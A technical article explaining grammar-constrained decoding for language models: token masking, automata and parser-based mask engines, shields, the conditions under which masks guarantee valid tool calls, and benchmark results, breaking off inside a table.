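# Grammar-constrained decoding as a safety layer for language models

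## Tokens, grammars, masks and shields

Grammar-constrained decoding makes a language model produce text in a fixed formal format, such as a database query or a data record that another program will read. The model writes its output in small pieces, and before each piece a separate program works out which continuations the format still allows and gives all the others a probability of zero. The finished text therefore has the required form even where the model would otherwise have written something else. Engineers also call this structured or guided decoding, and the blog of vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, uses these names interchangeably.

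Most developers want grammar-constrained decoding for reliability, because a malformed record can crash the program that reads it. The same mechanism also matters for safety, because many language models now work as agents, writing commands that software carries out, such as deleting a file or issuing a refund. If the format has no way to express a certain command, the model cannot issue it through that channel, even if a bad instruction or an attacker's text has made that command likely. How much protection this gives depends on the details of tokens, grammars and probabilities.

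### Next-token sampling

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are strings from a fixed list called its vocabulary. A token is often a piece of a word, and sometimes a whole word or several punctuation marks. Vocabularies often hold ten thousand tokens or more, according to *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023). GPT-2, the older OpenAI model they tested on, has 50,257.

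Given the text so far, s, the model computes one number for every token v in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, z(v). It can be any real number, and a higher logit means a likelier token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(v | s) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary.

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. Since an exponential is never zero, every token keeps some probability unless rounding reduces it to zero. Training or a carefully worded prompt can make an unwanted token extremely unlikely but can't rule it out, which is much of the reason for using masks.

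A sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end of the output. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, as Shin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers*, write it:

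p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 thus has a probability of 0.36. Instead of drawing tokens at random, a decoder can use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, or beam search, which extends several partial outputs in parallel and returns the one with the best score at the end. Constrained decoding works with any of these methods because it changes only the probabilities they use.

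### Three ways to write down a format

In computer science, a formal language is a set of strings. The set {read, delete} is a language with two members, and the set of all valid queries in SQL, the standard database query language, is an infinite one. To enforce membership, a program needs a finite description of the set. Three kinds of description are in common use.

A regular expression is a pattern of characters, alternatives and repetitions. For example, `19[0-9]{2}` matches "19" followed by any two digits. Willard and Louf used almost exactly this pattern to constrain a mid-sized GPT-2 when asking it what year Noam Chomsky was born. Without the pattern, the model rambled about a Professor Chomsky born "in about 1895". With it, the model answered 1952. The correct year is 1928, so the constraint ensured only that the answer was a four-digit year.

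A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) gives the usual definition of a formal grammar, which has four parts: placeholders (non-terminal symbols), the symbols that may appear in a finished string (terminal symbols), the rules, and one placeholder from which every derivation starts. The grammar is context-free if each rule replaces a single placeholder regardless of what stands around it. One line is enough for an example:

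`S → ( S ) | ε`

Here S is the placeholder, the vertical bar means "or", and ε is the empty string. The rule produces `()`, `(())`, `((()))` and so on, always with as many closing brackets as opening ones. No regular expression describes this set, because every regular expression corresponds to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. A machine with ten states can distinguish at most ten depths of nesting.

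Nesting matters because of JSON, a text format in which programs exchange data as named fields and values inside braces, often with further braces inside. A JSON schema is a document that specifies which fields a piece of JSON must have and what type of value goes in each. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) uses this short one:

`{"type": "object", "properties": {"value": {"type": "number"}}, "required": ["value"], "additionalProperties": false}`

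The schema accepts `{"value": 7}`. It rejects `{"value": "seven"}`, which has the wrong type, and `{"val": 7}`, which has the wrong field name. OpenAI converts each schema into a context-free grammar before generation starts, so a schema is in practice a convenient way to write a grammar. The company chose grammars over finite automata because a schema can refer to itself. One of its examples describes a web page element whose children are elements of the same kind, nested to any depth. Where the difference does not matter, "grammar" can refer to all three kinds of description.

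### A tool call as running example

Agents act through tools. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* defines a tool as functionality that the developer tells the model about, such as a weather lookup, and a tool call as a special kind of response in which the model requests a tool and supplies its arguments. The developer's application runs the corresponding code and sends the result back to the model. So the model only writes text, and other software acts on that text to change files or bank accounts.

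Consider a tool that manages files and accepts calls of the form {"action": "read" or "delete", "path": any string}. As a grammar, with the placeholders in capitals:

```
CALL   → {"action": "ACTION", "path": "TEXT"}
ACTION → read | delete
TEXT   → any string
```

(The last line leaves out JSON's rules about quotation marks inside a string.) The call `{"action": "read", "path": "/home/anna/notes.txt"}` belongs to this language, but the same call with `"write"` as its action does not. The action field allows only two words. The path field is a free-text field, where the grammar accepts anything, so a call to delete the only copy of Anna's thesis is as valid as a call to delete a harmless log file.

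While the model is still writing, its output is not yet in the language of finished calls, but it is a valid prefix if some continuation would put it there. The fragment `{"action": "del` is a valid prefix because `ete", "path": …` can follow. The fragment `{"action": "wri` is not, because no continuation would turn it into a call in the language.

### Masking

Let A(s) be the set of tokens that can follow the partial output s so that the result is still a valid prefix. The end marker belongs to A(s) only when s is already a complete string of the language. Shin and colleagues require each task to supply a function, which they call nextTokens, that returns this set. The mask is the rest of the vocabulary, the list of tokens that the grammar forbids at this step. Masking replaces the model's probabilities p with new ones, p′:

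p′(v | s) = p(v | s) / Σ p(u | s) if v is in A(s), where the sum runs over the tokens u in A(s);

p′(v | s) = 0 otherwise.

Software often gets the same result by changing the scores. *PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021), a system for generating SQL, gives every rejected token a score of minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the softmax gives these tokens zero probability, and its division makes the probabilities of the remaining tokens sum to one.

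Suppose the output so far is `{"action": "` and, to keep the sums short, that the vocabulary has only five tokens. With invented logits the step looks like this:

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | In A(s)? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| write | 3 | 20.09 | 0.636 | no | 0 |
| read | 2 | 7.39 | 0.234 | yes | 0.665 |
| delete | 1 | 2.72 | 0.086 | yes | 0.245 |
| del | 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 | yes | 0.090 |
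| Sure | −1 | 0.37 | 0.012 | no | 0 |

The three allowed tokens together have a probability of 0.352, and dividing 0.234 by 0.352 gives the new value for `read`, 0.665. The mask allows `del` because it starts the word "delete". If the sampler draws `del`, the next mask will forbid every token that does not continue towards "delete", including `read`, which the current mask allows. A program must therefore recompute the mask after each token, and most of the engineering effort goes into doing this quickly. OpenAI makes the same point with its short schema, where an opening brace is valid at the start of the output but invalid once the model has written `{"val`.

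At any one step, masking does not change the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens, so `read` remains 2.72 times as likely as `delete`. But masking redistributes the probability of `write` among the allowed tokens, which makes deletion more likely. The probability that the model chooses to delete rises from at most 0.118, the sum for `delete` and `del`, to 0.335. Such shifts add up over a whole output, and their combined effect cannot be seen from a single step.

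### Shields

Reinforcement learning has its own method for blocking actions. An agent learns by trial and error. It chooses an action, the environment changes and returns a numerical reward, and the agent adjusts its choices to collect more reward in the long run. This is a bad way to learn when errors cause damage. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) therefore added a component they called a shield, an idea that Bloem and others had earlier proposed for systems in general.

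A shield blocks or replaces an agent's actions so that the system never violates a formal specification. An algorithm constructs the shield in advance from the specification and a coarse model of how the environment can behave. The shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from at every step, or sit after the agent and replace a chosen action only if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues require both correctness, meaning that no run of the system breaks the specification, and minimum interference, meaning that the shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation.

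The specification is again a formal language, but its symbols are observations and actions instead of characters, and its strings are the system's permitted histories. "Safety" here means precisely that every forbidden history has a finite prefix whose continuations are all forbidden. Such a prefix is the counterpart of `{"action": "wri`.

The paper's small example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second and 0 to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear on the valve, the controller must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres would commit the controller to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres while nothing flows out, and the specification requires the level to stay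 below 100. The shield therefore has to act well before a violation. Its guarantee also depends on the figures for the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues promise correctness only for environments that conform to the model, so the guarantee would not hold if the pipe delivered 3 litres per second.

A token mask resembles a shield in the first placement, with tokens as the actions and a grammar as the specification, but the two techniques developed separately.

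### From parsers to model services

Constrained decoding is older than large language models. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* cites a 2006 paper on it by Tromble and Eisner. Among neural systems, it was used most in semantic parsers, which translate English questions into formal queries. By 2018 researchers had built parsers that could produce only well-formed SQL, but Scholak and colleagues point out that these needed a special vocabulary or model architecture, and so could not use an ordinary pretrained model. Other groups let the model finish its queries and then discarded the invalid ones. This worked with any model but required generating many candidates in parallel, in one case 100.

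In 2021 two groups applied the constraint to unmodified pretrained models. Shin and colleagues had GPT-3 turn questions about eight domains, from basketball to recipes, into a restricted form of English that a program could convert into database queries. With 200 training examples per domain, the constrained version scored between 4 and 21 percentage points higher than the unconstrained one. Some of that gain may be due to the search method, though, because the constrained runs tracked ten partial outputs at a time and the unconstrained runs used greedy decoding, which tracks only one.

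PICARD was tested on T5, a family of models from Google. On Spider, a benchmark of questions about many databases, 12% of the queries from the largest T5 tested failed to execute. With PICARD, 2% were unusable, all because the search ended without a valid query. PICARD also checks queries against the database itself. Without it, a T5 model asked for the phone numbers of some professionals invented a column `cell_phone` where the real one was `cell_number`. PICARD rejects such a name while the model is writing it. The average time per query rose from 2.5 to 3.1 seconds. The share of queries that matched the reference answer rose by about 4 points, less than half the fall in invalid queries.

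The technique became general in 2023. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* presented grammars for 14 language tasks, and 13 of the grammars change with the input (a grammar may, for instance, list only the people and places that a particular name could refer to). Willard and Louf released Outlines, an open-source library that looks up the allowed tokens in a prebuilt index, whereas earlier tools tested the whole vocabulary at every step. Users of commercial models could do little with either because services such as OpenAI's did not provide the full next-token probabilities, so the providers had to build in masking themselves.

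OpenAI introduced "JSON mode" in 2023, which made valid JSON more likely but did not hold the output to a particular schema. Structured Outputs followed in August 2024, and OpenAI named Outlines among the open-source libraries that had inspired it. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, an older GPT-4 scored below 40%, a new model with special training scored 93%, and the same new model with masking scored 100%. With GPT-5, OpenAI later let developers use a context-free grammar to constrain a tool's input, as described in *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*.

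Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documented a public beta for two models in November 2025. Anthropic now offers the feature on all its models, and its *Strict tool use* describes applying it to the arguments of tool calls. OpenAI and Anthropic each support a different part of the JSON Schema standard. Of the two, only OpenAI accepts schemas that refer to themselves. Anthropic's grammars also leave out numerical bounds, so if a developer needs an integer of at least 100, the mask ensures only that the output is an integer, and the developer has to check its size afterwards.

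## How a grammar is turned into a token mask

The simplest way to compute a mask is to append each token in the vocabulary to the output so far and run a parser on the result. If no valid string begins that way, the mask excludes the token. This method is correct but slow. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the parser has to run that many times for every token the model writes. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan et al., 2024) reports that this approach took 66 milliseconds per mask on a JSON grammar. In another test in the paper, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters took only about 6 milliseconds per token. Faster methods therefore do most of the computation once, before generation starts, and leave a lookup or a short check for each step.

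### A table of states for regular expressions

Standard algorithms convert a regular expression into a finite automaton. It has a fixed set of states, an alphabet of characters, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and character, a start state, and a set of accepting states. It reads a string one character at a time and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state.

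Suppose a refund tool takes an amount with exactly two decimals, written as the pattern `[0-9]+\.[0-9][0-9]`. The plus sign means "one or more", and the backslash marks the point as an ordinary character. Five states are enough, because the automaton only has to record how much of the amount is already there. With a toy vocabulary of six tokens, the table looks like this:

| State | Written so far | `7` | `42` | `.` | `.5` | `3.1` | `A` |
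|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | nothing | 1 | 1 | – | – | 3 | – |
| 1 | one or more digits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | – |
| 2 | digits and the point | 3 | 4 | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | one decimal | 4 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 4 (accepting) | two decimals | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Each number is the state the automaton reaches after reading the whole token, and a dash means the token is masked out. The end marker is valid only in state 4.

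Willard and Louf fill in such a table token by token. For `42`, their algorithm finds every state with a transition for the character 4 (states 0 to 3) and follows the automaton from each of them. From state 3, the 4 leads to state 4, which has no transition for 2, so the algorithm adds `42` only to the lists for states 0, 1 and 2. Once the table is complete, generation needs no parser. If the model writes `42`, the automaton moves to state 1, whose row allows everything except `A`. If the model then writes `.5`, the automaton moves to state 3, where only `7` is allowed, and the amount becomes 42.57. The time needed to find the right row does not depend on the size of the vocabulary or the length of the output. Some earlier tools, by contrast, matched the whole output against the pattern again at every step.

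The table also needs a check for dead states. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and dead if none does. A token is valid only if it leads to a live state. Because these paths are defined over characters, a live state can still have no token that leaves it. Without the token `7`, for example, state 3 would still be live, but generation would get stuck there at 42.5. Real engines usually avoid this by assuming that every single character is also a token.

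Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, get the same kind of table from textbook operations. They use a transducer, an automaton that also produces output, to read tokens and output their characters. Connecting it to the automaton for a pattern gives a new automaton whose transitions are whole tokens. They report that this prepares a constraint about 7,000 times as fast as Willard and Louf's method. In one of their examples, the pattern is `(foo)+d`, meaning "foo" once or more and then a "d", and the vocabulary is `f`, `oo`, `foo`, `for` and `food`. The string "foofood" has two routes through the automaton, `foo` + `food` and `f` + `oo` + `food`.

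### Banning a word and banning a token

Blocking a single token may not forbid a word, because a string can have several tokenisations. In the earlier file tool example, a deletion had a probability of 0.335 after masking, split between the tokens `delete` and `del`. Suppose a developer tries to prevent deletions by masking out the token `delete` at every step. Renormalising gives `read` a probability of 0.881 and `del` 0.119, and after `del` the masks force the model to complete the word "delete". The probability of a deletion therefore falls only to 0.119. Removing "delete" from the ACTION rule lowers it to zero, because no valid call then starts with `del`.

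Any text has one canonical tokenisation, which the tokeniser produces by default, and usually many others. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) draws them as a diagram with a point for each position in the string and an arrow between two points for each token that matches the text between them. Every path from the first point to the last is one tokenisation. If the vocabulary contains `delete`, `del`, `ete` and the single letters, "delete" has five paths. If every substring of the word were a token, it would have 32, and each further letter would double the number.

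*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that non-canonical tokenisations typically have only a small probability, so models rarely produce them. In the experiments of *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024), the canonical tokenisation accounted for nearly all of a text's probability. Non-canonical tokenisations become more common in long outputs. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) proves that, with the usual kinds of tokeniser, one non-canonical step makes the entire rest of the sequence non-canonical. But these results describe models without a mask. Banning a token on the canonical path closes that path and makes the remaining tokens likelier, and some of these may begin another path to the same word.

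An effective word ban in a free-text field has to work on characters. An automaton for "any text without the word delete" needs six live states to track how many of the word's first letters, from zero to five, the text currently ends with. The sixth letter leads to a dead state. The table built from this automaton always forbids `delete` and any longer token that contains it, such as `undeleted`. After `del` it forbids `ete` but allows `e`, so the model can write "delet" but can't add the final "e". The ban covers every tokenisation of "delete" but only that exact spelling, so "Delete" and "erase" both pass. In a JSON string, the letter d can also be written as `\u0064`, so a ban inside a JSON field has to include escaped spellings too.

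### Why nested formats need a stack

As with the matching brackets earlier, a table of states cannot handle unlimited nesting. Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grammar for strings and nested lists, which in simplified form is:

```
VALUE  → STRING | LIST
LIST   → [ VALUE ( , VALUE )* ]
STRING → " TEXT "
```

The star means "any number of times, including none", and TEXT is any run of characters without quotation marks or backslashes. Three outputs can stop at the same place, in the middle of a string after the letter a, and still need different masks:

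| Output so far | `b` | `"` | `"]` | `"]]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"a` | valid | valid | forbidden | forbidden |
| `["a` | valid | valid | valid | forbidden |
| `[["a` | valid | valid | valid | valid |

Whether `"]]` is valid depends on how many lists are open. A pushdown automaton keeps track of this with a stack, where entries are added and removed only at the top. It has a small finite automaton for each grammar rule. When a rule refers to another rule, it pushes its current position onto the stack and enters the other rule's automaton. When that rule is complete, it pops the entry and continues from the stored position. After `[["a`, the stack holds two unfinished lists below the unfinished string.

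The number of possible stacks is infinite, so no program can prepare a mask for each one. XGrammar, the engine that Dong and colleagues built, therefore separates tokens by what they do to the stack. If a token stays within the current rule or enters a rule nested inside it, XGrammar can check it using only the position at the top of the stack, so it does this in advance and stores the results for each position. In the middle of a string in this small grammar, a backslash is always forbidden, while `b` is always valid, and so is `"`, because it ends the string exactly. The tokens `"]` and `"ab` end the string with characters left over. Whether those characters fit depends on what is further down the stack, so XGrammar has to check such tokens while the model is writing.

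For Llama 3.1 and a JSON grammar, only 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens depend on the stack in this way. Dong and colleagues cut this number to 120 by working out in advance what could follow each rule anywhere in the grammar. For example, only a comma or a closing bracket can follow a string inside a list, so XGrammar can reject `"ab` beforehand and leave only tokens like `",` and `"]` to check later.

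Adding the stored results cut the average time per mask from 38 milliseconds to 0.154. Two smaller changes, merging tiny rules into the rules that use them and the look-ahead at what can follow, cut it further to 0.018 milliseconds. The stored results take up 0.46 megabytes instead of 160 because at most positions a grammar either allows almost all tokens or forbids almost all of them, and XGrammar stores only the exceptions. XGrammar also keeps past stacks in one shared tree, so it can undo recent tokens quickly. This helps with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them.

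The remaining work needs only the CPU, so it runs at the same time as the model, which uses the GPU. When Dong and colleagues turned on XGrammar in one serving engine, the time per output token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds.

### Tokens that cover several grammar symbols

Parsers for programming languages usually rely on a lexer, which groups characters into the grammar's terminal symbols, such as names, operators and numbers. The parser then checks only the order of these symbols. A language model's tokens can cross the boundaries between them. Koo and colleagues note that in the call `foo(x="bar")`, a model may write `x="` as one token, which contains a variable name, an equals sign and the start of a string. Forcing the model to keep to the grammar's boundaries can make its output worse.

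Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, explain their solution with a tiny language. It has two terminal symbols. B is an "a" followed by one or more b's, and C is an "a" followed by one or more c's. A valid string alternates between them, starting with B and ending with C. If the model has written `ab`, the lexer is inside a B, and each of the six tokens leads to different terminal symbols:

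| Next token | Terminal symbols that can result | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| `a` | B B or B C | yes, as B C |
| `b` | B | yes |
| `c` | none | no |
| `ab` | B B | no |
| `ac` | B C | yes |
| `aba` | B B B or B B C | no |

The tool GreatGramma computes in advance which sequence of symbols each token produces from each state of the lexer. Many tokens produce the same sequence, so the parser has to test far fewer sequences than there are tokens. GreatGramma then finds the sequences that are valid whatever the parser's stack contains and those that are never valid. While the model writes, GreatGramma tests only the remaining sequences and looks up the tokens that belong to them.

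An earlier tool, SynCode, built a similar table but included every sequence of symbols up to a fixed length, even those that no token can produce. GreatGramma, from Park and colleagues, leaves those sequences out, which is why its preprocessing was 17.71 times as fast as SynCode's, averaged over simplified grammars for Go, Java and Python and three vocabularies. Its preprocessing was 30 times slower than that of Outlines, which prepares very little for context-free grammars and instead tests every token during generation. Outlines therefore took several seconds per token, and GreatGramma computed masks about 550 times as fast. GreatGramma also computed masks 2.73 times as fast as SynCode, excluding the Go grammar, on which SynCode forbade some valid tokens.

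The lexer also restricts what can be parsed because it always takes the longest match. It reads the two closing brackets in the Java type `List<List<T>>` as the right-shift operator `>>`, so a parser that expects two separate brackets rejects correct code. The Java grammar in the test has no such types, so the timings don't show the problem.

### Classifying the whole stack at once

GreatGramma and XGrammar still run a parser for some tokens or sequences at each step. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) remove this parsing in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*. They prove that the combinations of lexer state and parser stack in which a given token is valid form a regular language. A finite automaton can therefore read the stack as a string and determine whether the token is valid.

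The nested lists show why this is plausible. To decide whether `"]]` is valid, an automaton reads down the stack from the unfinished string and checks for at least two open lists. For the four tokens in the table of nested lists, the infinitely many possible stacks fall into three classes: no open list, one open list, and two or more. Each class has its own mask. Parser stack classification merges the automata for all tokens into one and stores a mask for each class. At each step, the program reads the stack once and retrieves the mask. The time this takes can grow with nesting depth but does not depend on vocabulary size.

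Li and colleagues compared their method with four existing engines by feeding all of them the same prewritten texts. The fastest competitor was LLGuidance, which arranges the vocabulary as a tree so that rejecting the beginning of a token also rejects every longer token that starts with it. Parser stack classification was 300 to 700 times as fast as LLGuidance on programming languages and about 30 times as fast on JSON schemas, where it took 2.3 microseconds per mask against 73. Both they and Park and colleagues tested Java grammars taken from SynCode with Llama 3's vocabulary, although on different computers:

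| Engine | Preprocessing (seconds) | Time per mask (milliseconds) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 2.5 | 13,726 | Park and colleagues |
| SynCode | 2,294 | 49 | Park and colleagues |
| GreatGramma | 167 | 24.7 | Park and colleagues |
| GreatGramma | not given | 21.4 | Li and colleagues |
| XGrammar | not given | 310 | Li and colleagues |
| Formatron | not given | 394 | Li and colleagues |
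| LLGuidance | not given | 1.35 | Li and colleagues |
| Parser stack classification | 467 | 0.0024 | Li and colleagues |

The method has to preprocess each grammar, which can take a lot of time and memory. With Llama 3's vocabulary, the Java grammar took almost 8 minutes and 41 gigabytes of memory, and a grammar for SQL took 78 minutes and 255 gigabytes. A provider can do this once per grammar and vocabulary and share the result. A typical JSON schema took 28 seconds. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, faster generation makes up for that time, compared with LLGuidance, after about 25 seconds of generating with the schema. The gain shrinks for larger models, whose own computation takes up most of each step. The method handles only deterministic grammars, in which the parser never has to follow two possible readings at once. Most programming languages and JSON schemas can be written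 in this form.

### Tools that change with every request

Even 28 seconds is too long for an agent whose list of tools changes between requests. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026; a different team with the same two surnames) simulated this with 100 requests, each using a random set of 100 tools from a pool of 1,908. No complete grammar occurred twice, but 80% of the grammars' parts had occurred before, because many tools take the same kinds of argument. XGrammar-2 therefore gives each part a fingerprint computed from its structure and reuses the stored results when the same part appears in another grammar.

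XGrammar-2 can also prepare each position of a grammar when the model first reaches it, whereas XGrammar prepares every position in advance. On a large collection of JSON schemas, this change alone cut average preprocessing from 4,960 to 612 milliseconds but raised the time per mask from 46 to 722 microseconds. Reusing parts and compressing repetitions reduced preprocessing to 5 milliseconds and the time per mask to 126 microseconds. Compression matters for schemas that allow, say, up to a thousand characters in a field, because a plain automaton needs a separate state for each count, while XGrammar-2 mostly uses one state and a counter. In a test with tool calls, XGrammar-2 prepared a grammar in about 10 milliseconds, while XGrammar needed more than 1,000.

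Agents also mix ordinary prose with tool calls in a single output. XGrammar-2 lets the model write freely until it completes a registered tag such as `<function=get_weather>`. The grammar for that tool's arguments then applies until the call ends, when the model can write freely again. On four small models, this kept total tool-calling time within 6% of the time without any constraint.

### One correct mask, many engines

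Papers report very different speeds for the same engine. Dong and colleagues measured XGrammar at under 40 microseconds per mask on JSON schemas, but in the tests of parser stack classification it took 26 milliseconds, about 700 times as long. The schemas, the computers and the version of XGrammar all differed. LLGuidance took 73 microseconds in the parser stack classification tests but between 250 and more than 1,000 microseconds in the XGrammar-2 paper. Developers choosing an engine therefore have to time it on the grammars their application will use.

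The masks themselves should not differ at all. The definition of a valid prefix refers only to the set of valid strings, so two grammars for the same set must give the same mask at every step, as Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove. The cost can still differ enormously. Both of these grammars describe every non-empty string of a's and b's:

```
TEXT → a TEXT | b TEXT | a | b
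TEXT → TEXT TEXT | a | b
```

Two grammars can allow the same strings but take different amounts of work to parse. One might build each string from left to right in only one way, while the other can split a long string in a huge number of ways. A parser that records all of these ways has to add more entries at each step as the string grows, in proportion to the square of its length. A developer can therefore rewrite a grammar for speed without changing what the model can write.

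Two engines sometimes produce different masks for the same grammar, which means at least one has a bug or takes a shortcut. In 2025, Park and colleagues could not get XGrammar to work on any of their three programming languages, although a later version handled at least 99.7% of the samples in the tests of parser stack classification. In those tests, Formatron accepted only 67% of the valid SQL samples, apparently because it rejected column aliases (temporary names for columns in a query). Users soon notice these errors because they block valid output. When the mask serves as a safety measure, wrongly allowing a token is more dangerous, because the output usually looks normal until the model writes something forbidden. According to Li and colleagues, SynCode accepts certain invalid tokens by design, since it saves time by examining only the first two terminal symbols in each token.

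## What a mask guarantees, and how that compares with a shield

OpenAI's guide *Structured outputs* promises that the model "will always generate responses that adhere to your supplied JSON Schema", but it also explains how to handle responses that do not. The promise is based on a simple theorem, and the exceptions occur when one of the theorem's premises is false.

### The guarantee as a theorem

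Let L be the set of strings that the grammar accepts, and assume that L contains at least one string. The premises are:

1. At every step, the mask allows only tokens that leave the output a valid prefix of L.
2. The mask allows the end marker only when the output is already a complete string of L.
3. The decoder applies the mask at every step.
4. The program that reads the output uses the same grammar, so it accepts exactly the strings in L.
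5. Generation ends, and it ends with the end marker.

Under these premises, the reading program accepts the output, whatever the model, the prompt and the sampling method.

The proof is by induction. Generation starts from the empty output, which is a valid prefix because L is not empty. Each allowed token extends a valid prefix to another valid prefix, so the output is a valid prefix after every step. Generation ends only when the decoder draws the end marker, which the mask allows only after a complete string of L. The finished output is therefore in L, and the reading program accepts it.

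This proof does not depend on the model's probabilities. Even if an attacker who controls the whole prompt raises a forbidden token's probability to 99%, the mask still sets it to zero.

The rule about the end marker is enough by itself to make every finished output valid. But a decoder with only that rule could write `{"action": "wri` and then have no way to finish. The rule about valid prefixes prevents such dead ends. If a valid prefix is complete, the decoder can choose the end marker. Otherwise, at least one character can follow it, and real vocabularies usually contain each character as its own token. So an exact mask, which allows every token that leaves a valid prefix and no others, always leaves the decoder at least one token to choose from.

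### How the premises fail

Engines build their masks from a grammar, which they often have to translate from a JSON schema. If the translation drops a rule, the mask allows a larger language than the developer specified. An engine that ignored the refund tool's two-decimal requirement would let the model write 42.5. The theorem would still hold for the larger language, and the mistake would go unnoticed until another program checked the output. If the translation is too strict, all outputs are valid, but the model can't produce some that it should be able to.

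Sometimes the decoder doesn't apply the mask at all. When a Claude model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal message takes precedence over the schema, according to Anthropic, so the application may receive prose where it expects a record. OpenAI returns refusals in a separate field for the same reason. These exceptions are deliberate, but a service can also skip the mask by accident. In *Structured output not working via the OpenAI compatible layer*, a thread on a Google developer forum, users complained that output from Gemini models had sometimes not followed their schemas since 28 October 2025. One response had a field called `story` instead of the required `answer`. A correct mask would have prevented this, so the service either applied no mask or applied one that didn't match the schema. A later reply announced several improvements and asked the users to try again.

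The reading program may also use a different grammar from the mask. Anthropic does not guarantee that the output will match the capitalisation of values listed in a schema. Its example schema allows "Conversation topic 3", but the output may contain "Conversation Topic 3", with no error or warning. This is harmless for topic labels. But suppose a file tool is allowed to delete only the folder "Old notes", and the computer also has a folder called "Old Notes". The output could then name the folder that the developer did not allow. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalisation when comparing such values. The file tool would also have to use the matching name from its own list instead of the model's spelling.

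Generation can stop before the output is complete. Both OpenAI and Anthropic let developers set a maximum number of tokens, and an output that reaches the limit is cut off there. A content filter or a stop sequence can also cut it off. A stop sequence is a string chosen by the developer that ends generation as soon as the model writes it. The damage is limited with JSON objects, because an object without its last brace is incomplete and the program reading it will reject it.

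In other formats, truncated output can still be a valid command. Suppose an agent writes SQL under a grammar that requires every deletion to specify which rows it applies to. The model is writing `DELETE FROM logs WHERE year < 2020` but hits the token limit after `logs`. The mask would have forbidden the end marker at this point, but the limit ends generation anyway. The database's own grammar is more permissive and accepts `DELETE FROM logs` as a complete command, which deletes every row. An application should therefore check why generation stopped, which both providers report, before it runs anything.

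An output can also follow the grammar at every token and never finish. The refund pattern `[0-9]+\.[0-9][0-9]` sets no limit on the digits before the decimal point, so a model that keeps choosing another digit never reaches it. OpenAI describes a common version of this problem with its older JSON mode, in which the model may write whitespace until it reaches the token limit if the prompt does not ask for JSON. JSON allows any amount of whitespace between symbols, so when the model gives most of its probability to ordinary prose and the mask forbids it, a space may be the most likely token left.

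A grammar with bounded repetition rules this out. Under the pattern `[0-9]{1,4}\.[0-9][0-9]`, the longest amount has seven characters. Every token adds at least one character, so generation with an exact mask ends after at most eight tokens, including the end marker. A token limit of eight or more therefore can't cut the output short, and the premise that generation ends follows from the grammar. Free-text fields are harder to bound. Anthropic, for instance, does not support length limits on strings, and its patterns accept simple repetition counts but not complex ones with large ranges.

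### JSONSchemaBench

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests how often real engines keep the guarantee. It covers four open engines (Guidance, llama.cpp, Outlines and XGrammar) and the services of OpenAI and Google. The test uses 9,558 JSON schemas that developers wrote for actual use. Most come from public GitHub repositories. Others describe function signatures, the Washington Post's content system, or settings for Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers.

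Geng and colleagues distinguish three senses in which an engine can cover a schema:

- Declared coverage: the engine processes the schema without rejecting it or crashing.
- Empirical coverage: the output that the engine produces in the experiment is valid under the schema.
- True coverage: the engine's constraint is equivalent to the schema, so it permits every valid output and blocks every invalid one.

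The theorem holds only if the mask has something close to true coverage, or at least blocks every invalid output. Sampling cannot establish this because a schema usually has infinitely many valid and invalid outputs. Geng and colleagues therefore report a compliance rate, which is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. Among the GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields, XGrammar accepted 69% and produced valid output for 28%, a compliance rate of 41%.

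For the open engines they used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, gave it two examples in the prompt, and generated one output per schema with greedy decoding. An engine had 40 seconds to prepare the grammar and another 40 to generate, and running out of time counted as a failure. The table gives compliance rates in percent for five of the eight collections in this test:

| Schemas | No mask | Guidance | llama.cpp | Outlines | XGrammar | OpenAI |
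|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function signatures | 90 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
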